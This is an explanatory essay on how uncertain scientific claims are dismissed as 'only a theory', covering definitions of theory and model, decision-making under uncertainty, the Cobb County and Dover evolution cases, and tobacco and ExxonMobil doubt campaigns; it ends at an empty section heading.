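# "It is only a theory": how uncertain scientific models are dismissed and communicated, from evolution to catastrophic AI risk

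## The words "theory" and "model", and the argument built on them

People who reject a scientific claim often say that it is "only a theory", or that its scientists admit they are uncertain. Either remark can be used as a reason to disregard the claim, an argument called here the "only a theory" dismissal. Opponents of evolution have pressed this argument on American schools and courts for decades, and companies have used uncertainty to argue against the science of smoking and of climate change. More recently, people have used the dismissal against mathematical models of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. These models lack the century and a half of evidence that supports evolution. Someone who calls them unproven may be describing them fairly, avoiding the question of what to do about them, or both.

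### Hypotheses, theories, laws and models

In everyday speech, a theory is a guess or hunch that nobody has checked. The US National Academies' *Science and Religion*, a page for students and the general public, gives the example of a person who has "a theory about why that happened" based on fragmentary evidence. The phrase "in theory" is even more dismissive. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, writing for the blog 13.7 Cosmos & Culture (2016), looked it up in the New Oxford American Dictionary and found that it usually implies that the thing described does not happen.

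In science, a theory is an explanation of a range of facts. Plate tectonics, for instance, explains earthquakes, mountain ranges and the matching coastlines of Africa and South America by the movement of large pieces of the Earth's surface. A theory can be speculative or, if it has survived extensive testing, established. Official definitions often count only established theories. The National Academies say a theory has "a vast body of evidence" behind it, and *Definitions of Fact, Theory, and Law in Scientific Work*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, requires a theory to be "well-substantiated". The plainer definition has the advantage that calling something a theory leaves open how well tested it is.

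A hypothesis is narrower than a theory. It is a testable statement from which researchers deduce what they should observe. If the observations agree, the hypothesis gains provisional support; if they disagree, researchers change or abandon it. A law describes how some part of nature behaves under stated conditions. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two masses at a given distance but doesn't explain why they attract. A theory does explain, so no amount of evidence turns it into a law, although many people learn at school that a hypothesis becomes a theory and then a law.

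"Model" is the hardest of these words to define. A model is a simplified representation of a system that people use to explain or predict the system's behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* includes examples as different as a wooden car in a wind tunnel, the double helix of DNA and computer simulations of the global climate. Modelers usually leave things out, and they often add assumptions they know are false, such as surfaces without friction or buyers who know everything. Even a careful replica misleads anyone who assumes that its measurements scale up directly. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot multiply the water resistance by a hundred to get the real ship's resistance, because the two are related in a complicated, nonlinear way that the engineers have to work out separately.

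A formal model is one whose maker states it in mathematics, logic or code, so that its conclusions follow from listed assumptions. The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey is a standard case. Write x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators. The model consists of two equations for how fast each number changes:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

The model assumes that prey multiply at a rate a and die when they meet predators, which happens in proportion to xy, the product of the two populations. Predators multiply in proportion to the same meetings and otherwise die off at a rate d. These assumptions imply that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with the predators lagging behind the prey. Anyone who accepts the equations has to accept the cycles, but the equations themselves are open to dispute, and in one respect they are plainly false, since the prey in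 them never run short of food. In any formal model, only the step from assumptions to conclusion is certain.

When the equations are too hard to solve by hand, modelers use a computer simulation, which adds another source of error. An older edition of the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two checks on a simulation. Validation tests whether the equations represent the real system accurately enough for the purpose, while verification tests whether the computer solves them accurately enough. In practice, modelers often see only the final output and cannot do the two checks separately.

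Theories and models meet in more than one way. In physics a modeler usually works inside a theory: take Newton's laws, suppose two perfectly round and uniform balls in otherwise empty space, and the result is a model of a planet going round the Sun. *models* (2025), a physicist's teaching notes, describes a career of four decades in this manner, spent testing many models without once leaving quantum mechanics or relativity. A failed test there counts against the model and leaves the theory standing. But the Lotka–Volterra equations came from common-sense assumptions about animals, with no theory of populations behind them. A model of that sort has no established theory to lean on, and its standing depends entirely on its own assumptions and its own record. (Logicians use "model" in another sense again, for a structure that makes every sentence of a formal theory true. That sense plays no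 part in the public disputes.)

### Pence's speech and its premises

Mike Pence, then a congressman from Indiana and later vice president, dismissed evolution as only a theory in a speech to the House of Representatives on 11 July 2002. In the speech, *Theory of the Origin of Man* (Pence, 2002), he was responding to newspaper reports that a skull between six and seven million years old had upset the accepted picture of human descent. He said that Darwin never thought of evolution as more than a theory and hoped that fossils would one day prove it, which they had not done. He said that schools had nevertheless taught it as fact since the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher over evolution, and that a new theory had now suddenly replaced the old one. "The truth is it always was a theory", he said, and he asked that schools teach it as such and consider teaching other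 theories beside it. He named the biblical account of creation as one of these and also mentioned "the theory of intelligent design".

Pence never used the words "only a theory", and he did not ask schools to drop evolution. Set out in steps, the general form of the dismissal is this:

1. Evolution is a theory.
2. Theories are guesses.
3. So one may disregard evolution.

Pence drew a milder conclusion, that evolution is uncertain enough to be taught alongside its rivals. In an article for The Conversation, the chemist Paul Braterman reconstructs his argument: evolution is a theory, theories are uncertain, therefore evolution is uncertain.

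The flaw is an equivocation, an argument that seems valid only because a word changes meaning between its steps. Texas State University's *Equivocation* gives the example that laws imply lawgivers, and there are laws in nature, so there must be a cosmic lawgiver. The laws that imply lawgivers are statutes, while the laws in nature are regularities. The argument about evolution makes the same shift with the word "theory". If a theory is an unchecked hunch, then theories are guesses, but evolution is not a theory, because biologists have been checking it since 1859. If a theory is an explanation of a range of facts, then evolution is one, but not all such explanations are guesses. Neither meaning makes both premises true. Some scientific theories are guesses, but it doesn't follow that evolution is one of them.

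Stoneham (2003), in *On equivocation*, argues that a person who equivocates makes an epistemological error, not a logical one. The "only a theory" argument against evolution fits that description. Whichever meaning of "theory" is used consistently, the reasoning is valid but a premise is false, so the error lies in the speaker's grounds for believing the premises.

Pence also made an argument that does not depend on the word "theory". He inferred that because a new fossil had changed the story of human evolution, the story had never been secure. This confuses the claim that humans and other apes share ancestors with a much less certain account of which early species led to which. The skull affected that account, but Braterman counts it as further evidence for shared ancestry. In *Belief and knowledge*, the particle physicist Helen Quinn (2007) describes the general pattern. Geneticists may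 be redrawing the earliest branches of the tree of life, she writes, but their work will not undo the later branching, just as relativity left Newton's laws standing as a very accurate approximation under well-defined conditions. She blames some of the confusion on scientists and the science press, because they like to present a discovery as the overthrow of whatever came before. Pence had taken his account of the skull from coverage of this kind.

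His complaint that fossils had not "proven" evolution sets a standard that no science meets. The physicist Sean Carroll says that mathematicians and logicians prove things, while scientists become more and more confident in some beliefs. Carroll (2005), in *Theories, laws, facts*, adds that past a certain degree of support, continued skepticism is no longer wise, even though the claim is never proven. If a lack of proof were enough to disregard evolution, it would also be enough to disregard the claim that the Earth is round.

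### Why a better definition does not answer it

The usual reply to "it is only a theory" is that in science "theory" means something well tested, so calling evolution a theory is praise. This reply works well for atomic theory. It is a theory by anybody's definition, no one has seriously doubted it for over a century, and a person who says "atoms are only a theory" has plainly misunderstood something.

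String theory, which proposes that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, is a harder case because physicists have called it a theory for decades without experimental support. Gleiser, who defends the official definition, concludes that physicists are misusing the word and that "superstring hypothesis" would be more suitable. That may be so, but the reply was supposed to report what scientists mean by "theory", and Gleiser is proposing what they ought to mean. Darwin's usage raises the same problem, since he wrote of "my theory" when, as Braterman concedes, it was neither comprehensive nor well supported. *Unit One Background*, a National Park Service teaching text that gives the official definition, admits that scientists sometimes apply the word loosely to tentative explanations.

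Carroll thinks the labels "theory" and "model" carry no information about how true an idea is. He writes that he could invent a half-baked idea tonight, call it a "model" or a "theory", and nobody would care or even notice. He also gives the example of phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. It was still a theory after chemists found that it was false.

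Quinn agrees that "theory" and "hypothesis" have no unique meaning in physics, but she thinks that "the theory of" something, such as relativity or evolution, usually means an explanation with a great deal of evidence behind it. She says "model" usually means something less settled. But her own list includes an exception, the standard model of particle physics. It began as one model among many and is still called a model, though it is now one of the best-tested structures in physics. And an untested idea may be called a theory, so the words are a poor guide in any disputed case.

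"It's just a model" therefore has the same defect as "it's only a theory". According to the older Stanford entry, people use the phrase to mean that someone asserts a hypothesis tentatively or even knows it to be false. But almost every model is deliberately false in some respect, so a critic has to show that the falsehood matters to the conclusion. Assuming that ice is frictionless is harmless for some questions about a skater, but it ruins any prediction of when the skater will stop.

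*Language of science I* (Hooper, 2007), a letter to *Physics Today* in answer to Quinn, proposed that a recognized body of physicists should promote well-established theories to "laws", starting with "Einstein's laws of relativity", and that biologists should do the same for evolution. Hooper reasoned that the public already hears "law" as firm truth and "theory" as little more than a guess. But the proposal would blur the difference between describing a regularity and explaining it. It also wrongly ranks laws above theories. Carroll, for example, considers the standard model much closer to the truth than Newton's law of universal gravitation. Worse, having a committee award the title of "law" would concede to skeptics that titles are what counts.

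Explaining what scientists mean by "theory" makes that concession too. Defending evolution by saying it has earned the name "theory" implies that an idea without the name has earned nothing. A skeptic can accept the definition and then dismiss last week's simulation as "not even a theory". The simulation's maker, in turn, cannot claim evolution's standing by pointing out that evolution is a theory too. We learn nothing about rumors from either argument.

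Braterman advises against arguing about the word "theory". He would agree that evolution is a theory, as gravity is, and go straight to the evidence. The family tree that biologists draw from molecules matches the one they draw from anatomy. Fossils, anatomy and DNA all indicate that whales are close relatives of hoofed mammals and split from them in the Eocene, the epoch that began about 56 million years ago. He would explain what a scientific theory is only after presenting such evidence. He cites no test of this approach on an audience, but its logic is sound because the disputed premise is about the evidence. He does not discuss the fact that the approach helps only people who have evidence to present, and a defender of string theory would have little.

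Quinn wants scientists to state directly how well they know something, from established fact to hunch. She would drop "scientists believe", because listeners take it as either a statement of faith or an admission of doubt. But she does not expect better wording to solve the whole problem. She reports that strangers on airplanes readily accept that astronomers have found a planet around a distant star, though nobody saw it and its existence was inferred from the star's motion and the laws of gravity. The same strangers balk at dark matter, which physicists infer in the same way. They seem to be influenced more by how strange the conclusion sounds than by the reasoning. Her evidence is a handful of conversations, but if she is right, people will dismiss a claim that sounds outlandish whatever scientists call it.

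### A version without the wordplay

A careful skeptic can drop the word "theory" altogether and argue as follows:

1. The evidence for X is weak.
2. Acting on X would be costly.
3. One should not pay a high cost on weak evidence.
4. So one should not act on X, at least for now.

This argument does not equivocate, so defining "theory" does not answer it. It fails against evolution because the evidence for evolution is not weak, but it can be right in other cases. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes the dossier on Iraqi weapons that the British government published in September 2002. The intelligence assessments behind the dossier contained warnings about how limited the evidence was. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, later found that the dossier had left these warnings out or failed to make them clear.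 After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who objected in 2002 that the evidence was too weak to justify a war would have been using this argument soundly.

The argument's doubtful step is the rule that one should not make large sacrifices on weak evidence. How large a sacrifice is too large depends on what happens if one does nothing and X turns out to be true. One can guard against something without believing it will happen, as households do when they insure against a fire they think very unlikely. The original dismissal hides this distinction because "disregard" can mean "do not believe" or "do not prepare for", and a reason not to believe X is not automatically a reason not to prepare for it.

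The word "uncertain" is just as ambiguous. Van der Bles and colleagues list four sources of scientific uncertainty: variation in samples, shortcomings of measurement, limited knowledge of the underlying process, and disagreement among experts. To weigh the argument from weak evidence, it helps to sort uncertainty slightly differently, by what it would take to remove the doubt.

Technical uncertainty is uncertainty stated as an error range, an interval or a probability. India's 2014 national survey estimated that the country had between 1,945 and 2,491 tigers. That range gives no reason to doubt that India has tigers, and a bigger survey would narrow it.

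Doubt about a model's structure is doubt about whether the calculation was the right one to make. A flipped coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, or nearer 51% if it started heads up. A US penny spun on its edge comes up heads only about 20% of the time, according to one report that van der Bles and colleagues cite. Using the figure for flipping to predict a spin would give the wrong answer, however many decimal places the figure had. The same would be true if someone had swapped in a coin with two heads.

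Expert disagreement is uncertainty that arises because qualified people reach different conclusions. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, some American intelligence officers put the chance that he was in the compound at 30 or 40%, and others at 80 or 90%. President Obama summed up the discussion as "basically 50–50". That may have been a sensible basis for a decision, but neither group had given that figure, and a listener who heard only "50–50" would not learn that the officers disagreed.

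Ignorance means not knowing what the possibilities are. A list of suspects may leave out the culprit, and the real mechanism may be one that no scientist has thought of yet. Van der Bles and colleagues observe that it is hard to put a probability on "none of the above".

These conditions often occur together, and the one that has been quantified tends to get the most attention. One survey of violent deaths in the Iraq war up to June 2006 estimated 601,027, with a 95% interval from 426,369 to 793,663. Another estimated 151,000, with an interval from 104,000 to 223,000, which does not overlap the first. Each interval reflects the technical uncertainty of one survey and leaves out the larger uncertainty, which lies in the gap between the two surveys.

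The same review also distinguishes direct uncertainty, about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence for it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link to cancer equally strong for both. Many readers took this to mean that the two are equally dangerous, but strong evidence can point to a small danger. Deciding on a precaution is difficult when the evidence is weak but the danger it points to is large.

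The appeal to uncertainty also rests on an equivocation. It moves from "scientists admit that they are uncertain", which may refer to an error range around a well-attested effect, to "nobody really knows", which describes ignorance. A company that wants to avoid regulation can exploit this shift. When someone promotes public doubt about a finding for a purpose like that, rather than to improve understanding, it is called manufactured doubt. But the speaker's motive does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, so one has to examine the finding itself.

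### From "uncertain" to "wait"

Even when the uncertainty is real and everyone describes it correctly, whether to wait depends on how likely the loss is, how large it would be, and how much a precaution would cost and reduce the risk. In an invented example, there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000, and a precaution that costs 20 would halve that chance. The precaution lowers the average loss from 50 to 25, so it saves 25 on average and is worth buying. Someone who declined it because the loss "probably won't happen" would be making a bad choice, even though the loss probably won't happen.

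Now suppose that nobody can vouch for the 5%, and that the chance may lie anywhere from 1% to 10%.

| Chance of the loss | Average loss without the precaution | Average saving | Saving minus the cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | −15 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | +5 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | +30 |

The saving runs from 5 to 50, and the uncertainty now matters to the choice because the range of estimates includes 4%, the break-even point at which the precaution saves exactly what it costs. A range from 5% to 40% is far wider, but the precaution is worth buying everywhere in it. If the range is only 1% to 3%, the precaution is never worth buying. "The experts can't agree on a number" is therefore no argument until someone says which side of the break-even point the numbers fall on.

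The true chance could also be at either end of the range. Going without the precaution costs 30 at the top, while taking it wastes 15 at the bottom, which is the end the skeptic points to. If 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the true figure, the average chance is 5.5% and the average saving is 27.5, which is still more than the precaution costs.

Waiting is easier to defend if one learns something in the meantime. Suppose a study could reveal which of the two equally likely figures is right. Buying the precaution at once costs 47.5 on average, including the losses that remain. Knowing the answer, one would buy at 10%, for a total of 70, and decline at 1%, for a total of 10, which averages 40. The study is therefore worth up to 7.5. But the danger continues during the study. If the precaution will cost the same later, and a fraction f of the danger falls within the waiting time, waiting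 adds 25 × f to the average cost, so it is worthwhile only while f is below 0.3. "Wait for more evidence" is good advice when evidence is coming and most of the danger falls after it arrives, but if no study is under way, waiting amounts to declining the precaution.

The precaution may also work less well than expected. If it cuts the chance by a quarter instead of by half, it saves only 12.5 at a 5% chance, less than the 20 it costs. A skeptic who doubts the remedy can accept everything the scientists say about the danger and still reasonably refuse to pay.

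All of this arithmetic assumes there is a probability to put in. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes distinguished quantifiable risks from a deeper uncertainty that cannot be quantified. On their view, "from 1% to 10%" may be as unfounded as "5%" was, since somebody still had to choose the ends of the range. Van der Bles and colleagues mention the distinction but organize their review differently, because the practical examples they studied divided between statements about the matter itself and statements about the quality of the evidence. In its discussion of simulations, the older Stanford entry similarly warns that computing power can tempt scientists into calculations that deserve less trust than they receive, for example when they run probabilities forward through a model and then treat the output as fit for decisions.

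The objection is weak against an insurer with records of a hundred thousand similar houses. It is strong when the event has never happened, as is true of all the AI catastrophes that formal models describe. But it does not justify waiting. Anyone who declines the precaution to save money is judging that the chance is below 4%, and if nobody has grounds for a figure above 4%, it is hard to see what grounds there could be for one below it. One can still work out the break-even point and ask whether anything known about the process puts the chance above or below it. Someone who takes Knight's distinction strictly will answer that for some questions nothing does. The choice then has to rest on other considerations, such as whether the precaution and the loss are each reversible.

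## Court records and company documents: evolution, tobacco and climate

Most people who call a finding uncertain leave no record of their reasons. School boards and large companies sometimes do, because lawsuits force them to testify and hand over their files. Those records show that some people who dismissed a finding as "only a theory" believed what they said, while others were following a plan to keep the question open.

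### Bryan and Reagan

William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, led the American campaign against evolution in the 1920s. His New York Times article *God and Evolution* (Bryan, 1922) said that the subject aroused little interest except where it concerned human beings. After moving to Florida, he lobbied for a law against teaching human evolution "as true". *"Theory" in Theory and Practice* (Branch and Mead, 2008) quotes his explanation to a state legislator that a book that merely mentions evolution as a hypothesis informs students about views people hold, which is very different from teaching it as fact. Florida's legislature passed a resolution in 1923 that called such teaching "improper and subversive" but did not forbid it. Tennessee banned it outright two years later, and Bryan went there to help prosecute John Scopes.

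Bryan wrote a long closing speech for the trial, calling evolution "millions of guesses strung together", but never delivered it. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Scenes from the Trial and Its Aftermath*, the defense gave up its own closing argument and asked the judge to have the jury find Scopes guilty, which denied Bryan the chance to give his. He died days later, and publishers released the speech as his last word on the subject.

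Bryan's argument came from an older idea of science. Branch and Mead, who both worked for the NCSE, follow the historian E. Brooks Holifield in tracing it to the way nineteenth-century American theologians read Francis Bacon. On that reading, a scientist's main job is to collect facts. Theories are secondary and always doubtful, because no theory accounts for all the facts. A person who thinks this way really believes that scientific theories are inferior to facts, so he is not playing on two senses of "theory". Scientists were abandoning the idea by the time Darwin published. Darwin made fun of it in an 1861 letter, comparing such a scientist to someone who counts the stones in a gravel pit and notes their colors. Bryan still held this view some sixty years later, and there is no sign that he was pretending.

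On 22 August 1980, while visiting a gathering of conservative preachers and politicians in Dallas as a presidential candidate, Ronald Reagan said of evolution, "It is a theory, it is a scientific theory only". He added that scientists no longer thought it as infallible as they once had. Creation/Evolution Journal's *Reagan Favors Creationism in the Public Schools* (1980) places the remark in his address to a crowd of more than 10,000, while Time's *"Scientific" creationists challenge the theory of evolution* presents it as his reply to a question. All the accounts, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Campaign Roundup (1)*, agree that he wanted schools that taught evolution to teach the biblical account too.

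Reagan called evolution a "scientific theory", the term its defenders ask people to use, but he meant to diminish it. Time's reporter noted that he was wrong about what most scientists believed but that his political instincts were better. School officials in Dallas were already recommending books that taught "two models" of the origin of life.

His remedy failed in court. The First Amendment forbids the government to establish a religion, and in 1987 the Supreme Court held that a state violates it by requiring schools to teach "creation science" alongside evolution. Opponents of evolution then tried disclaimers. One Louisiana school board made teachers read out a statement that mentioned the "Biblical version of Creation", and a federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 1999. Each defeat ruled out a more explicit option, until opponents were left with a sentence about the word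 "theory". Lawyers therefore shaped much of the wording of the disputes that followed.

### The Cobb County sticker

In March 2002, the school board of Cobb County, near Atlanta, adopted a textbook sticker that said "Evolution is a theory, not a fact, regarding the origin of living things." It also urged students to keep an open mind and consider the material critically. Until then, the district had kept human evolution out of the courses required for graduation, and some science classes used textbooks with the pages on evolution removed. The district now planned to teach the subject as the state required and to buy new books. Marjorie Rogers, a parent who described herself as a six-day biblical creationist, organized a petition with about 2,300 signatures that asked for a warning at the front of the books. The board asked its lawyers for wording that a court would accept, and staff pasted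 the stickers, which covered no subject other than evolution, into the new textbooks.

Five parents, led by Jeffrey Selman, sued. Judge Clarence Cooper of the federal district court ruled on 13 January 2005. He had to decide whether the board meant to promote religion and, separately, whether the sticker had that effect. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, reproduces his ruling.

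On the first point, Cooper believed the board members, whom he found highly credible. Laura Searcy, who firmly opposed teaching any alternative to evolution, testified that the board had singled evolution out because it was the only topic in the curriculum causing controversy. Betty Gray, another member, wanted children to feel safe saying what they thought in science class. Cooper concluded that the members wanted to encourage critical thinking and, above all, to avoid offending families whose beliefs conflicted with evolution as the district prepared to make the subject compulsory.

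Cooper ruled against the school board on the sticker's effect. Religious opponents of evolution had been asking school boards for exactly this distinction between theory and fact, and a reasonable observer who knew that would think the board had taken their side. Cooper also accepted the argument of Kenneth Miller, co-author of one of the textbooks, that the sticker played on the everyday meaning of "theory" and made evolution sound like a hunch. But he said that the problem was not whether the sticker's sentence was true.

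The evidence about students came mainly from one science teacher, Wes McCoy. He testified that some students cited the sticker to argue that evolution does not exist, that others took it to mean evolution was "just" a theory, and that he lost teaching time clearing up the confusion. McCoy opposed the sticker, so evidence from other classrooms would be useful too. On the other side, school officials had received no complaints in over two years that anyone was teaching religion in science class.

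McCoy had offered the board a different text before it printed anything. He called evolution "a scientific theory, or explanation, for the nature and diversity of living things", stated that most scientists accept it and some question it, and asked students to approach *all* scientific theories with an open mind. His version corrected both the board's use of "theory" and its phrase "the origin of living things". That phrase confuses how living things diversified, which evolution explains, with how life first began, a separate question on which scientists know much less. One member thought McCoy's text weak, and the board kept its lawyers' wording.

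The same confusion came up at the appeal hearing in December 2005. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Panel critical of evolution sticker ruling* reports that Judge Ed Carnes called the sticker's words "technically accurate" and defended singling out evolution on the ground that the step from nonlife to life was the greatest gap in scientific theory. That is a fair comment on the origin of life, but a poor reason to warn students about common descent.

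The appeals court never settled the matter. In May 2006 it vacated (cancelled) Cooper's judgment because it could not tell from the record when the board had received Rogers's letter and petition, both of which Cooper had treated as influences on the board. The judges found no proof that the letter arrived before the vote, and the only matching petition in the file dated from well after the vote. NCSE's *Selman vacated and remanded* points out that an Atlanta newspaper had reported Rogers telling the board about her petition at the meeting where it voted. The judges listed at least eighteen factual questions for Cooper to resolve and stated that they were deciding none of the legal ones.

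Both sides prepared to argue the case again. According to the Pew Research Center, supporters of the sticker argued that it prompted students to think critically and that defenders of evolution shouldn't be afraid of questions. Americans United, a group for the separation of church and state that had taken over as the parents' lead counsel, obtained a new trial with a fresh round of evidence, but the trial never took place. The ACLU's *Georgia School Board Drops Defense of Anti-Evolution Stickers* (2006) announced that the board had agreed in December 2006 not to order any sticker with similar wording or otherwise undermine the teaching of evolution. The district had already removed the stickers from its 35,000 biology textbooks after Cooper's ruling. The parents got what they wanted, but no higher court decided whether the sticker was lawful.

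### Kitzmiller v. Dover

In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to tell students about gaps in Darwin's theory and about intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause must have produced living things. Ninth-grade biology students would hear a statement that Darwin's theory is "not a fact" and has gaps, and that they could consult the intelligent-design book *Of Pandas and People*. The science teachers refused to read the statement, so administrators read it to the students. The administrators also told them that there would be no discussion and that their teachers would not answer questions about it.

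Directly after its remark about gaps, the Dover statement defined a theory as "a well-tested explanation that unifies a broad range of observations", nearly the same words as in Miller's biology book. The statement was still misleading. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John E. Jones III of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that it presented evolution, unlike everything else the students were learning, as "just a theory". Steve Fuller, an expert witness for the board, had also conceded that the statement was misleading. Like Cooper, Jones used expert testimony to reason about what a hypothetical, well-informed student would conclude, without any test of the actual class.

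Jones found that the board had acted on an expressly religious agenda. He wrote that its members' testimony was full of selective memories and "outright lies under oath". He also ruled that intelligent design was a religious view and "not a scientific theory". The court thus treated "scientific theory" as a standard that an idea must meet. The board had tried to use "theory" to disparage evolution, and it lost partly because intelligent design did not meet that standard.

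The famous decision bound only one federal district in Pennsylvania, though observers expected other judges to take notice (Education Week, 2006). Dover's voters had replaced most of the board by then, and the new members did not appeal. Jones had also borrowed Cooper's passage about "theory" and "hunch" from a ruling that the appeals court cancelled five months later.

The two cases show that a speaker's honesty is a separate matter from the merit of what he says. The Cobb County judge believed the school board and the Dover judge did not, but both boards had told students much the same thing about evolution, and it was no more accurate in Cobb County than in Dover.

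### Applying the label to everything

The Cobb and Dover texts were misleading because each board applied a true remark about theories in general to evolution alone. Florida, by contrast, applied the label "theory" evenly. In 2008, days before the state board of education voted on new science standards, opponents of evolution won a change that inserted "the scientific theory of" before mentions of evolution. But the board added the same prefix to plate tectonics, cells, atoms, electromagnetism and the Big Bang, and the standards defined a scientific theory as the most powerful explanation that scientists have to offer. Branch and Mead thought the change clumsy and unnecessary but concluded that it had done the standards no real damage.

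Montana's Senate Bill 235, introduced in 2023, would have treated every theory alike in a much more drastic way, by limiting science lessons to "scientific fact". It defined this as an indisputable and repeatable observation of a natural phenomenon. A teacher who followed the bill literally could have shown a class that a dropped ball falls, but could not have explained why or taught atomic theory. The bill, which applied Bryan's view of science to the curriculum, died in committee.

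Other recent bills use the word "theory" to let rivals to evolution into the classroom. A 2024 West Virginia law protects teachers who answer students' questions about "scientific theories" of how the universe or life began; an earlier draft named intelligent design. A 2025 North Dakota bill that would have added intelligent design to the state's science standards failed. After Dover, West Virginia's vaguer wording has an obvious appeal. The law doesn't specify which ideas count as scientific theories, so someone would have to sue over a particular lesson to find out.

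### Tobacco: the call for more research

The cigarette companies had a harder task than the school boards, because the finding they opposed threatened their sales and the evidence for it kept growing stronger. By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumors in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the leading American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where they agreed to respond jointly, and they hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to help. A few weeks later they ran the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers in which they questioned whether the evidence was conclusive and promised to pay for research. The body they set up to fund that research later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

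Some of the executives may have believed their own case at the start. Hill & Knowlton's notes from 1953 describe the industry as convinced that the charges had no sound scientific basis. A 1969 internal document at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson stated, "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The US Surgeon General had by then concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and the document did not argue that the facts were wrong.

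The companies did pay for a great deal of research. In Galison and Proctor's *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, a conversation between two historians of science, Robert Proctor estimates that $450 million went through the council between 1954 and the 1990s. The money supported more than 7,000 papers, and scholars who received it later won at least ten Nobel Prizes. According to Proctor, the council generally did not interfere with results and told scientists to publish what they liked. The bias was in the choice of questions. The council favored basic virology, genetics and immunology, along with studies of other hazards such as radon and carpet fumes. Proctor compares the recipients to miners whose employer sends them to dig where he knows there is no gold, so that he can report that they found none.

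For this reason nobody could detect the plan by reading one of the papers, each of which might be excellent work. It was visible only in the research program as a whole or in the companies' private files, where they called the council a "front" and a "shield". In Imperial Tobacco's words, "research must go on and on". As long as it did, the companies could cite it as proof that the question was still open, and a critic who objected seemed to be against research. Galison and Proctor both consider this the cleverest part of the scheme.

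The companies also raised the standard of proof until no evidence could meet it. They argued that smoking could not be a cause of cancer unless every smoker got cancer and every cancer patient had smoked. By the same reasoning, Proctor says, drunk driving doesn't cause accidents, since many drunk drivers get home safely and many sober ones crash. Pence's complaint that nobody had proven evolution is similar. The companies could also mislead people with true statements. Smoking causes about 90% of lung cancers, but a speaker who lists a dozen other real causes leaves listeners with the impression that smoking is just one cause among many.

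Once the evidence became overwhelming, the companies began to argue in court that smokers had always known about the danger and had chosen to take the risk. They cited surveys in which some 90% of Americans in the 1950s had heard that smoking causes lung cancer. Proctor answers that having heard a claim is different from believing it, and that many people had also heard about aliens in Area 51. It is also hard to maintain that everybody knew about a danger that the companies were spending millions to describe as an open question.

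Proctor has often testified against the companies as an expert witness, so he isn't neutral, but the main finding doesn't depend on his word. In 2006, after a long trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. It is much harder to say how many people smoked because of the campaign, since addiction and ordinary advertising also affected smoking in the same years.

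### Climate change: the Luntz memo and ExxonMobil's projections

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave similar advice about climate change in a 2002 memo for his party's politicians. He warned them that if the public came to believe the science was settled, its views would change accordingly, so they should continue to make "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He also wrote that the scientific debate was closing against them but had not yet closed, and he treated this as a reason to act soon rather than to reconsider. In 2019 he told a group of senators that he had been wrong about climate change.

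A memo like this proves what one adviser recommended, but other records are needed to show who did such things. *Sowing doubt and undermining science*, from the Erb Institute, a business and sustainability center at the University of Michigan, summarizes work by Thomas Lyon and Mireille Chiroleu-Assouline on how companies create doubt among policymakers. Some companies attack the credibility of scientists and environmental groups directly. Others pay think tanks, whose political leanings an outsider may find hard to judge. ExxonMobil, for example, funded a television advertisement about carbon dioxide by the Competitive Enterprise Institute that ended with the line "they call it pollution, we call it life". In 2017 another think tank, the Heartland Institute, reportedly sent science teachers more than 25,000 copies of a book on why scientists disagree about climate change, and it planned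 to send over 200,000. Officials could also create doubt from inside government. Indur Goklany of the Interior Department put misleading language about a lack of consensus into at least nine of its scientific reports, according to the New York Times.

ExxonMobil is the best-documented company, because its own scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested the warming projections that company scientists had reported in internal documents and academic papers between 1977 and 2003 against the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, about the same as government and university scientists at the time. They also rejected the idea of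 a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

That same year, ExxonMobil ran an advertisement in the New York Times under the heading "Unsettled Science". The company's scientists did have uncertainties, such as the "give or take 0.04", but the company presented this technical uncertainty to the public as something much closer to ignorance.

ExxonMobil rejects this account. It says that people who claim "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions, and has accused Supran and Oreskes of selecting documents to suit their argument. Its spokesman also pointed to a New York court, which in 2019 cleared the company of defrauding investors. That case concerned what the company had told shareholders about the future costs of climate regulation, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving it of responsibility for contributing to climate change.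 The charge of selective reading is more persuasive as a general warning, since the views of company scientists are not necessarily the company's, and a manager who read one of these projections in 1982 could reasonably have wondered whether it would prove correct. The charge is harder to apply to the statements of 2000, because by then the warming was visible and outside scientists had reached the same view.

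### The US climate dispute of 2025 and 2026

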